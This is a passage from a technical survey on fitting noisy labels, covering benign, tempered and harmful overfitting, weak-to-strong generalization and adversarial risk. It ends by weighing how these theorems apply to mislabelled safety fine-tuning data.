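where $y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1, $\mu$ is a fixed signal vector and $z$ is random variation in $p$ dimensions. Each training label is flipped independently with probability $\eta$, which must be below 50%. The model is the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest vector $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, including the flipped ones. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the same $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ that developers use for reward models, converges to the direction of this classifier whenever a linear classifier can fit all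 the labels.

If $z$ has variance 1 in every direction, the error measured against equally noisy test labels is at most

$$\eta + \frac{C}{(1-2\eta)^2}\left(\frac{\eta n}{p} + \frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2} + \frac{p}{n\|\mu\|^4}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The leading $\eta$ is there only because the test labels are noisy too. Overfitting is benign if the rest shrinks to zero.

For Gaussian variation, Hashimoto and colleagues found almost exactly when overfitting is benign. If the dimension $p$ is much larger than $n^2$, overfitting is benign when the signal's length $\|\mu\|$ is much greater than $(p/n)^{1/4}$, and provably not benign when the length is of that order or smaller. They also allow data with more extreme values, but then need more dimensions. If they assume only that the random components have bounded fourth moments, their condition requires $p$ to be of order $n^3$.

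A simple calculation shows how a classifier can fit a wrong label and still be right about new cases. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples in 100 million dimensions, the signal has a length of 100, and a fifth of the labels are flipped. The random part of each input has a length of about 10,000, a hundred times that of the signal. The classifier is then close to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

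On a flipped training example, the example's own random part contributes about 100 million to the score in favour of the wrong label. The signal it shares with the other examples contributes only about 6 million in favour of the correct label, so the model predicts the wrong one. A new example's random part is not in the sum, so its score is about 6 million in favour of the correct label, with random variation of about 300,000. The sign is therefore almost certain to be correct.

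The same model would fail at regression. If we rescale its scores to about ±1 on the training examples, they are only about ±0.05 on new ones. The smaller scores matter less for classification because a score of 0.05 has the same sign as a score of 1.

A stronger signal helps less when some labels are wrong. With clean labels, the error bound keeps falling as the signal grows, but when some labels are flipped, the term $\eta n/p$ remains however strong the signal is. A mislabelled obvious case lies far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the classifier has to rely more on random variation to fit it. The term is still tiny if there are many more dimensions than examples. Hashimoto and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same behaviour in a more restricted setting, so the term isn't just a weakness of their proof method.

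Practical classifiers usually also have an intercept, a constant added to every score that lets them favor one label overall. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, showed that overfitting can still be benign with an intercept. The intercept acts like an extra feature with the same value on every example, which makes the examples slightly more alike. The data may therefore need more variation to keep the examples nearly orthogonal, with inner products that are small compared with their lengths. If the variation is equal in all directions, the earlier conditions already guarantee this. Otherwise, the total variance must be at least of order $n^2/\eta$.

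This condition requires more dimensions when labels are less noisy, though Kondo interprets it the opposite way. Reducing the flip rate from 20% to 2% makes the threshold ten times higher. The $1/\eta$ factor probably comes from the method of proof, since it would be odd if fewer wrong labels made overfitting more dangerous, and the condition for clean labels doesn't contain the factor. Kondo notes that the conditions are sufficient, not necessary.

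### Two-layer networks

Linear models have no hidden layers, so these results might not apply to neural networks. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer of any width. Gradient descent trains the hidden layer, while the output weights stay fixed. The data again consist of two classes centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with well-behaved random variation around each centre.

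The theorem has a condition for each of the main quantities, all involving the same large constant $C$ and a small allowed probability of failure $\delta$:

- The dimension $p$ is at least $C$ times the larger of $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2\log(n/\delta)$.
- The squared length of the signal, $\|\mu\|^2$, is at least $C\log(n/\delta)$.
- The share of wrong labels is at most $1/C$.

Training also has to start from small weights and take small steps. Under these conditions, the network eventually fits every training label, and its error against noisy test labels is at most

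$$\eta + 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{Cp}\right).$$

With the numbers from the linear example, $n\|\mu\|^4/p$ is 1,000, so the second term is negligible unless $C$ is very large. It is less clear whether the theorem allows a flip rate of 20%. That would require $C$ to be at most 5, and the proof shows only that some sufficiently large constant works. The theorem covers a fixed share of wrong labels, but that share could be well below the 20% to 40% that researchers usually estimate for preference data.

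Frei and colleagues' theorem allows wrong labels to depend on the input in any way, as long as their overall share is small, which seems to cover the content-dependent errors that auditors find in safety data. But the theorem also assumes that two inputs from the same class have almost nothing in common except the class signal. The data therefore has no topics, so a network cannot learn a wrong rule about one. Real requests do fall into topics. Whether the theorem's assumptions are realistic for language models is a separate question.

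Frei and colleagues also show that in their setting the loss on every example falls at roughly the same rate. Since the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the network fits each one mainly through its own random variation, and a wrong label is hardly more difficult to fit than a correct one. The weighting described earlier gives mislabelled examples more influence as training continues, but here their losses stay close enough to those of the other examples that they never dominate the training.

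All these results depend on near-orthogonality, which requires a great many dimensions. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes many more dimensions than examples.

### When a rare correct label looks like a mistake

So far, the strongest case for fitting wrong labels is that it does no harm. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model may have to memorize labels to be as accurate as possible. On this view, the main obstacle to accuracy is too little data on rare cases, and label noise matters less.

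Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, some common and some rare. In long-tailed data, each rare subpopulation is a tiny share of the total, but together they make up a large share. For example, a training set of 10,000 requests might contain 2,000 that are each the only one of their kind. If each of those kinds turns up about once in every 10,000 new requests, together they account for a fifth of the requests the model will receive. A model that ignored every one-off label as a likely mistake would have to guess or apply a general rule on that fifth.

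A rare correct label can look like a wrong one. Suppose the training data contain a single request about how to dispose of a particular laboratory chemical, labelled as one to answer, while the model refuses most requests that mention dangerous chemicals. The label might be a mistake, or it might be the model's only evidence about a legitimate kind of request. The review *SoK* (2023) notes that during training, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. A learner therefore can't memorize the useful examples without also memorizing the mistakes.

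Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model reproduces it after training on it but probably wouldn't after training on only the rest of the data. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), a later paper by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, tests the theory with a similar measure. They estimated which training examples networks had memorized and which test predictions depended on them. The networks had memorized outliers and mislabelled examples, but also other examples that significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test cases.

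A theorem in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) may explain how memorizing detail can help. In their data, each input contains a feature common to its class and a patch of random detail that varies differently from class to class. A network that memorizes this detail learns some of the pattern typical of each class, which helps it classify unusual examples for which the common feature isn't enough. Earlier theorems treated the detail as equally random in every class, so there was nothing useful to learn from it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can also combine what they have memorized about several rare features. However, Xu and Chen's labels are all correct and the noise is in the inputs, so their theorem supports memorizing unusual examples but not memorizing wrong labels.

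Feldman and Zhang say their theory is about data that are long-tailed and "mostly noiseless", and a rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model's general rule is right about 90% of rare requests, and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. Among 1,000 kinds of request that each appear once, the rule and the label disagree on 140. The label is right in 95 of those cases and the rule in 45. A model that memorizes every label will therefore get 50 kinds of request wrong in the future, compared with 100 if it follows its rule.

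If the flip rate rises to 20%, the model that memorizes everything is wrong about 200 kinds, while the model that follows its rule is still wrong about 100. Memorizing helps only if the flip rate is lower than the rule's error rate on rare requests. At the flip rates estimated for preference data, the rule would have to be wrong on more than a fifth of those requests for memorizing to help. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) similarly warns that memorizing errors may make a model worse when the noise rate is high.

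Feldman's argument is therefore strongest for carefully checked labels on unusual requests, where a pretrained model's general rule is likely to fail. Even there, the wrong labels contribute nothing, and the model fits them only because it has to in order to learn the correct labels that look like them.

### Strong students and weak teachers

A developer may use a small, cheap model to label safety data for a larger one, which can then fit all the smaller model's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered most of the performance it would have had with human labels, but it did less well on harder tasks such as reward modelling. Researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalization, and they call the weak model the "teacher" and the strong one the "student".

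Wu and Sahai (2025) proved in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* that a student can fit a very bad teacher's labels exactly and still become almost perfectly accurate. In their model, the teacher learns from $n$ correct labels and then labels a larger set of $m$ new examples. The student fits those $m$ labels with a minimum-norm interpolator. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, no better than guessing. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if $m$ is large enough and 50% otherwise.

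The student's features make this possible. Both models are linear, and the student has access to every feature the teacher uses, so it could copy the teacher completely. But the feature that determines the correct label stands out more clearly in the student's representation than in the teacher's. Wu and Sahai write the student's score on a new example as $\lambda x_* + g$, where the sign of $x_*$ is the correct label, $g$ is independent noise and $\lambda$ measures how much of the signal has survived. The student's accuracy is then

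$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan(\lambda).$$

This is about 53% when $\lambda$ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. The teacher's labels contain a little of the true signal and a lot of error, but the error is spread over many directions that are weak in the student's representation. With enough labelled examples, the signal builds up faster than the error.

The teacher's errors are a fixed function of the input, not random flips, and the student could learn that function. The theorem therefore shows that a model can fit content-dependent errors without learning them as a general rule. The errors do no lasting harm here because they depend mostly on features that matter little in the student.

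The setting is still very favourable to the student. All features are Gaussian, they far outnumber the labelled examples, and one of the student's strongest features alone determines the correct label. Wu and Sahai expect a student to imitate its teacher if the labelled examples far outnumber the student's features, leaving no spare directions in which to store the errors, or if the teacher relies mainly on features that have moderate strength in the student's representation. In their simulations, which started from 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels, without the sharp jump that the theorem predicts for very large problems.

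*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes more precisely which errors a student copies. In its simplest example, the correct label is a random number $y$ with variance 1. The student has one feature equal to $y$. The teacher has only a noisy version of that feature, with 60% of its variance from $y$ and 40% from unrelated noise $\zeta$. Both models also have a very large number of weak random features.

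The teacher's best prediction is about $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its mean squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from predicting only 60% of the correct value and 0.24 comes from adding irrelevant noise. The student fits the teacher's predictions almost perfectly on the training examples, using its clear feature to fit $0.6y$ and its weak random features to fit the rest. On new examples the weak features contribute almost nothing, so the student predicts about $0.6y$. Its error there is 0.16, because its predictions are too close to zero, like the teacher's, but don't include the noise.

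These are squared errors, not shares of wrong answers. If only the sign of the prediction mattered, the teacher would be wrong about 22% of the time and the student almost never, because $0.6y$ always has the same sign as $y$. The result would be very different if the teacher's errors depended on a feature that was strong for the student. According to Xue and colleagues' main theorem, a student copies whatever part of its teacher's error it can express with its own main features. They turned this into a score that predicts, without using any correct labels, how well a student will do. In experiments with 52 language models, the score correlated strongly with the students' errors, including when they fine-tuned every parameter.

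In both theorems the student does well despite fitting the wrong labels. In Xue and colleagues' example, a student that used only its clear feature couldn't fit the teacher's noise, but it would also predict $0.6y$ and have an error of 0.16. Fitting the labels exactly therefore neither raises nor lowers the error in that example, and the improvement comes from the student's better features.

Students can also outperform teachers for reasons that have little to do with benign overfitting. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in random-feature networks, whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values, the student's error can shrink to the order of the square of the teacher's. This depends partly on when training stops, so the result doesn't show that a complete fit is best. *An Active-Bottleneck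 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that is no more capable than its teacher and trains without early stopping or any added penalty. With only $m$ labelled examples, the student's solution lies in an $m$-dimensional part of the parameter space, so the student can match every label it receives and still be unable to reproduce everything the teacher learned, including its errors.

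*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) extends the theory to a student with a nonlinear hidden layer. When data are scarce relative to the strength of the signal, the student fits the teacher's errors, which is harmless or harmful depending on the number of examples. When data are plentiful, the student corrects many of the teacher's mistakes early in training, but further training can make it worse.

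## Theorems in which fitting wrong labels does harm

The theorems in which fitting wrong labels is benign usually require many more dimensions than examples. With fewer dimensions, a new input is close to some training examples, and a model that fitted a wrong label on one of them may repeat the mistake. For several kinds of model, mathematicians have proved that more data never removes this error.

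Fitting noisy labels exactly can also leave a model vulnerable to someone who looks for mistakes, even when its average error is low. Such a model is right about almost every ordinary input, but a small change to most of those inputs would make it err. Under some conditions, fitting noisy labels exactly always produces such a model.

### Three limits

Mallinar and colleagues define the three kinds of overfitting by the limit of a method's expected test error, $\mathcal{R}_n$, as the number of training examples $n$ grows. They measure this error against noisy test labels. $R^*$ is the lowest error any model could achieve, and $K$ is the number of classes.

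| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | $\mathcal{R}_n \to R^*$ | $\mathcal{R}_n \to R^*$ |
| Tempered | limit above $R^*$ but finite | limit between $R^*$ and $1-\frac1K$ |
| Catastrophic | $\mathcal{R}_n \to \infty$ | $\mathcal{R}_n \to 1-\frac1K$ |

With two classes and a 20% flip rate, $R^*$ is 20% and random guessing gives an error rate of 50%. "Tempered" covers every error rate in between, so we can infer little from the term alone about how much harm the fit does.

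Here the number of dimensions stays fixed as $n$ grows. In most theorems on benign overfitting it grows faster than $n$, so a method that is benign in that setting can be tempered when the number of dimensions is fixed.

Mallinar and colleagues worked out the conditions for kernel regression, which predicts a new label from a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on a similarity function called the kernel. A "ridge" parameter $\delta$ sets how much the method may depart from the labels, and at $\delta = 0$ it fits them all exactly. Each kernel has a list of eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which have the same role as the variances of the directions in linear regression. For noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the limits are:

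- $\sigma^2$, the best achievable, if $\delta > 0$ or if the eigenvalues fall as slowly as $i^{-1}\log^{-\alpha} i$ with $\alpha > 1$.
- $\alpha\sigma^2$ if $\delta = 0$ and the eigenvalues follow a power law, $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$.
- Infinity if $\delta = 0$ and the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $i^{-\log i}$.

The harm from an exact fit differs greatly between two popular kernels. Similarity falls exponentially with distance in the Laplace kernel, and exponentially with the square of the distance in the Gaussian kernel. The Laplace kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law with $\alpha = (d+1)/d$ in $d$ dimensions, so an exact fit adds an error of $\sigma^2/d$, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster, and an exact fit is catastrophic.

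These results start from an approximate formula, derived with methods from physics, that is less accurate in low dimensions. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, the formula gives an added error of $\sigma^2$. With a lot of data, that kernel joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which adds only $\frac23\sigma^2$, though the overfitting is tempered in both cases.

The results also bear on neural networks, because an infinitely wide network trained to the end behaves like kernel regression without a ridge. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, the kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law, so the theory predicts tempered overfitting. Early stopping acts much like a ridge, so it should make the same networks benign.

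### Copying the nearest label

The simplest method that fits every label is to copy the label of the most similar training example. As the data grow, the nearest example gets so close to the new input that both almost always have the same correct label. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the copied label is wrong 20% of the time. More data doesn't lower this error, since the nearest label is as likely to be wrong as any other. The error is 32% when measured against equally noisy test labels.

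A majority vote among several neighbours does much better. At the same flip rate, it is wrong about 10% of the time with three neighbours, 6% with five and 0.4% with fifteen. If the number of neighbours grows with the data in proportion to $\log n$, the error goes to zero. The vote doesn't fit the wrong labels, because a mislabelled training example's neighbours usually outvote it. Both methods use the same noisy data, so almost all of the 20% error comes from fitting that data exactly.

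Exact fitting doesn't always do this harm, even in low dimensions. One method predicts by a weighted vote of all the training labels, where a label's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches its example. At a training input, that example's label outweighs all the others, so the method reproduces every label. A short distance away, the other labels outweigh it again. Mallinar and colleagues note that this method is benign with a suitable weighting. A wrong label then does little harm because its influence ends so close to the example.

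The majority vote relies on errors being scattered. If labellers misread the policy on some topic and 60% of its labels are wrong, copying the nearest label is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote among 101 neighbours is wrong about 98% of the time. Copying does better because it also reproduces the correct labels. When labellers share an error like this, avoiding an exact fit can make a model worse.

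### Networks that settle near the flip rate

Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to fit every label, and the networks' error rates also settled near the flip rate. This happened both on the digits described earlier and on an even easier task, in which the inputs had ten dimensions and the correct label was always the same.

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, analysed the easier task for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that training continued until the network met the first-order conditions for the maximum margin, which gradient descent approaches over time. With one-dimensional inputs and flip rate $\eta$, the clean test error is between a constant times $\eta^5$ and a constant times $\sqrt{\eta}$.

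The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring one-dimensional inputs that all have flipped labels. In each run, the network must give the wrong answer across at least one of the gaps between inputs. At a 20% flip rate, only about 0.03% of examples start such a run, so the bound is very weak. Under the stronger assumption that training reaches a local optimum of the margin problem, the error is proportional to the flip rate.

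In high dimensions the same networks are benign, and their error falls exponentially as the dimension grows. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* gives the required dimension as roughly $n^2 \log n$, which is about 7 million for 1,000 examples. At intermediate dimensions, Kornowski and colleagues found experimentally that overfitting shifts gradually from tempered to benign. They also proved that networks without bias terms, the constants added inside each unit, can overfit catastrophically.

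*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for deep networks without requiring very high or very low dimension. The networks have weights of only 0 or 1, and a fixed "teacher" network supplies the correct labels. The result covers both the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and a network picked at random from all that fit them. When labels are flipped independently at rate $\eta$, both networks have an error close to $2\eta(1-\eta)$ against noisy test labels. This corresponds to an error of about $\eta$ against clean test labels, the same as copying the nearest label.

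The proof depends on how many weights a network needs to memorize the flipped labels. Harel and colleagues built a network that does this with about 0.72 binary weights per example when 20% of labels are flipped, which is close to the theoretical minimum. The smallest network that fits the data is therefore not much larger than the teacher plus the weights that memorize the flips, and this small size limits how badly it can predict. If the label errors depend on the input, Harel and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the harm, and a weaker one.

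In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the argument to continuous weights, which most networks have. They picked a ReLU network at random from those of width $W$ that fit the labels, and let an adversary choose which labels to corrupt. If a small network could produce the correct labels and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupted, the random network errs on at most a fraction of about $W\epsilon$ of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. It rules out severe harm from a few wrong labels but does not limit the harm when 20% are flipped.

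### Slightly more parameters than examples

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied models with enough parameters to fit every label but not many more. The data have the same form as in the linear classification theorems, with Gaussian variation and randomly flipped labels. The number of parameters $p$ is a fixed multiple of the number of examples $n$, $p = rn$ with $r > 1$, and the signal must be strong compared with the variation.

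Training again leads to the maximum-margin classifier. If all the labels are correct, its error shrinks to zero as the data grow. With flip rate $\eta$, its clean test error is always at least

$$\min\left\{0.023,\ \frac{\eta}{cr}\,e^{-cr/\eta}\right\}$$

for some constant $c$, whatever the number of examples. Yet at some point in the first pass through the same noisy data, the classifier has an error that does shrink to zero. The noise alone therefore does no lasting harm here, and the remaining error comes from continuing until every label fits.

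The earlier theorem by Hashimoto and colleagues suggests why. Its error bound contains the term $\eta n/p$, which goes to zero when $p$ grows faster than $n$. If $p$ and $n$ grow in proportion, with $p/n = r$, the term stays at $\eta/r$.

The lower bound proves that the harm persists but gives almost no information about its size. With a 20% flip rate, ten parameters per example and $c = 1$, the bound is about $4\times10^{-24}$. The experiments are more informative. Wen and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with random label errors added. Accuracy on held-out images first rose and then fell sharply as the networks fitted the errors. With 20% of the labels corrupted, wider networks reached about the same peak accuracy as narrower ones but lost less of it by the end of training, as the theory predicts.

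They also saw held-out loss rise when they trained a network on ImageNet for 500 passes instead of the usual 90, and they link this to ImageNet's known labelling errors. This evidence is weaker, since loss can rise from overconfidence alone and ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in much more than label quality.

### Smooth fits in a fixed number of dimensions

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* shows that in a fixed number of dimensions, smoothness can cause the damage from fitting noisy labels, so training may not limit the damage even if it chooses the smoothest function that fits the data. The theorem covers functions that fit every noisy label and whose Sobolev norm, a measure of how large a function and its derivatives are, is within a factor $\gamma$ of the smallest possible. With high probability, the excess error of these functions stays above a positive constant however much data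 there is.

In $d$ dimensions, $n$ examples are typically about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label can't return to the correct value at once, so it stays wrong across a ball whose radius is some fraction of that distance. Each ball's volume is proportional to $1/n$. A fixed share of the examples have noisy labels, so the number of balls is proportional to $n$, and together they take up a fixed share of the space however large $n$ is.

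The theorem assumes that the inputs fill their region fairly evenly and that the correct function is smooth. It also applies only when the norm involves a certain number of derivatives, which is six or seven in ten dimensions with the usual squared measure of size.

The guarantee weakens quickly for less smooth functions. The lower bound on the error is proportional to $\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)}$, where $d$ is the dimension, $k$ is the number of derivatives and $p$ is the power used to measure their size. In ten dimensions with $k=6$ and $p=2$, the exponent is −10, so doubling the norm makes the bound about 1,000 times smaller. A function with a very narrow spike at each wrong label can avoid the harm entirely, as the weighted vote does.

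### Wrong answers close by

Even a narrow spike is a place where the model is wrong. Someone who can alter an input slightly may be able to move it onto one. Adversarial risk is the chance that some small change to an input makes the model err. For a classifier $f$, correct labels $f^*$ and changes of size up to $\rho$, it is

$$R_{\text{adv},\rho}(f) = P_x\big[\text{some } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le\rho \text{ has } f(z)\ne f^*(x)\big].$$

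Inputs here are lists of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting random label errors can make this risk large for any classifier, whatever its structure. Suppose the data fall into $N$ clusters of radius $\rho$. Together the clusters hold at least a share $c_1$ of the data, each holds at least $c_2/N$, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same correct label. If labels flip independently at rate $\eta$ and there are at least

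$$n \ge \frac{N}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least $c_1$ for changes of size $2\rho$.

For example, if all the data falls into 100 equally common clusters and the flip rate is 20%, about 3,800 training examples are enough for 95% confidence that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. Each cluster then has about 38 examples, and the chance that all of them are labelled correctly is about 0.02%. Any input in a cluster with a mislabelled example is within $2\rho$ of that example, which the model gets wrong. With a flip rate of 1%, about 76,000 examples are enough. More data makes the problem worse because it adds wrong labels.

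Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is right everywhere except on the exact inputs with wrong training labels. A new input almost never coincides with one of those, so the clean test error is zero, yet the adversarial risk is as large as the theorem requires. They also constructed data for which one family of models can't fit the noise and has zero clean test error and zero adversarial risk. A second family can fit every label with zero clean test error, but every model in it that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 10%.

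In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks that fitted all their training labels became easier to attack as more labels were flipped. Networks trained to resist attacks did not fit some of the wrong labels, but they also misclassified some unusual images with correct labels. Feldman's argument about rare cases has the same difficulty.

### How much data the guarantee needs

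Real data may not form clusters with a single correct label. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption. Choose any bounded region $C$ that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If labels flip at random and

$$n \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

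then with probability $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$ for changes of size $\rho$. If $C$ contains all the data, that is at least 25%.

The number of balls usually grows exponentially with the dimension. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem would require $10^{784}$ examples, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. A better proof can't close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data on a high-dimensional sphere for which some classifier fits $1.01^d$ noisy labels with almost no adversarial risk. The training examples are so far apart that a small change to a typical input doesn't reach any mislabeled ones.

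Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, found a similar dependence on dimension when the labels are numbers. They define adversarial risk as the expected squared error after an attacker has moved the input by up to $r$ in the worst direction. Methods that fit every label exactly can reduce error as fast as any other method when there is no attacker, but exact fitting unavoidably adds error when there is one. About $nr^d$ training examples lie within the attacker's reach, and the model must output the noisy label at each of them.

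If $r$ is much smaller than $n^{-1/d}$, the attacker usually finds no example within reach, and the harm is of order $nr^d$. Once $r$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$ or more, the adversarial risk no longer shrinks to zero. For slightly larger $r$, it grows with the amount of data, because the attacker has more labels from which to pick the noisiest. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". With a million examples and each feature between 0 and 1, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.000001 in one dimension, 0.25 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred. So in high dimensions, the theorem guarantees harm only for large changes.

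They also proved that a loose fit does no harm if each prediction may differ from its label by a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$. That is about the size of the largest error among $n$ labels with Gaussian noise, so a fit this loose doesn't have to fit any of the noise. A tolerance that stays constant as $n$ grows isn't enough.

Their simulations show the effect on a simple curve with 80 noisy training points between −2 and 2. The figures are median squared errors:

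| Method | No attack | Input moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, forced to within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, forced to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Weighted local fit through every label | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Smallest-norm ReLU network through every label | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods produce the same curve except at the training points, so they have the same error without an attack. Forcing the curve to within 0.3 of every label triples its error under attack.

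### Human errors and random flips

Random flips are nearly the most damaging kind of label noise in this theory. Paleka and Sanyal compared them with wrongly labelled training examples chosen by an attacker. Random flips produce at least half as much adversarial risk as the attacker can, if changes to inputs may be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Human mistakes did less damage than random errors in their experiments. They trained networks to fit every label in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong. On both datasets, these networks were harder to attack than networks trained on the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10 they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels.

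Paleka and Sanyal suggest this happens because people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. The mislabeled images scored above average on Feldman and Zhang's measure of memorization. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that the effect can occur in a simple model where half the data belong to a few common kinds and half to many rare ones. If the errors fall only on the rare kinds, some classifier can fit a moderate number of examples exactly with very little adversarial risk, whereas the same overall share of random errors makes every exact fit vulnerable.

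This is only partly reassuring for safety labels. Adversarial risk starts from an input drawn at random, so it gives little weight to rare inputs, but a person who wants a harmful answer can deliberately start from a rare request. Some DICES raters also consistently mislabelled good refusals, which are common in safety data, so labelling mistakes aren't confined to unusual cases.

### Accurate on average but easy to attack

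High dimension can keep wrong labels out of an attacker's reach, but whether it does depends on how the model fits them. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie on a line in a plane. Around each wrong label, a model can have a region of wrong answers that is very narrow on the line but widens just off it. Ordinary inputs lie on the line, so they rarely fall in the region. An attacker who moves an input slightly off the line can reach the region even when the input starts much further from the wrong label.

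The minimum-norm linear model has a similar weakness. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) showed that this model becomes extremely easy to attack under the same conditions that make its average error benign. In the earlier example with 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the label noise adds only about $0.02\sigma^2$ to the average squared error, but the model is still easy to attack.

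The weak coefficients that store the noise have a combined length of about $10\sigma$. Ordinary inputs vary along their direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical prediction shifts by only about $0.1\sigma$. An attacker who moves an input by 0.1 along that direction shifts the prediction by $\sigma$. This move is about 2% of the typical input's length of about 4.5, and it produces a squared error about 50 times the average error from the noise.

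In the general theorem, as the data grow, the average excess error goes to zero while the adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed size of attack, even if the correct function is hard to attack. Besides the conditions for benign overfitting, the theorem requires that the noise not be too small. In the example, its variance would have to be well above 0.01. Without noise, fitting every label doesn't make the adversarial risk go to infinity, so Hao and Zhang attribute that result to fitting the noise. They proved a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer whose parameters hardly move during training.

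A looser fit doesn't always solve the problem. Hao and Zhang also studied ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so doesn't fit every label exactly. If the variances of the directions and the importance of their coefficients both fall slowly enough, then with any penalty, either the adversarial risk explodes or the average error becomes many times larger than that of the exact fit. In the second case, the average error may still shrink to zero, but more slowly.

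The conflict disappears when a few directions contain nearly all the useful information. If the weak directions in the example are irrelevant to the correct label, a model that uses only the 10 strong ones has an average error from noise of about $0.01\sigma^2$, half that of the exact fit. The same attack adds only about $0.0001\sigma^2$ through the noise in the model's coefficients, instead of $\sigma^2$. Hao and Zhang point out that in practice we seldom know enough about the data to decide how many directions to keep.

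## Whether safety fine-tuning meets the theorems' assumptions

The theorems on both sides describe learners much simpler than a language model, and safety fine-tuning breaks each of their main assumptions to some extent. Some of these differences make wrong labels more harmful than the benign-overfitting results predict, while others make the model less likely to fit those labels at all. No theorem covers the whole procedure, so the claims below about the effect of each difference are inferences unless a named result supports them.

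### Errors that follow the content

Most results on benign overfitting assume that labels are flipped independently, or at least that the noise averages to zero for every input. Auditors of safety data find that errors cluster on particular topics and kinds of answer. A pretrained model already represents topics, so consistent labeling mistakes can teach it, for example, to refuse questions about medication, just as correct labels would teach it a correct rule.

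Suppose 10% of requests concern medication and 60% of their labels are wrong, while all other labels are correct. Overall, 6% of labels are wrong. If the same number of wrong labels were spread at random across all requests, a model that learned only the general pattern would make almost no mistakes. Because they are all in one topic, and most labels in that topic are wrong, the model gets every medication request wrong, which is 10% of all requests. Copying the nearest training label does better, as in the earlier comparison with a majority vote, with errors on only 6% of requests.

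Content-dependent errors therefore cause more total harm than the benign-overfitting theorems predict, but less of it comes from fitting the labels exactly. The harm appears as soon as the model has learned the topic, so early stopping is unlikely to prevent it. The theorems' other assumptions matter mainly for scattered errors, such as misclicks and mistakes on borderline cases that are randomly assigned to labellers.

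### Room to store the errors

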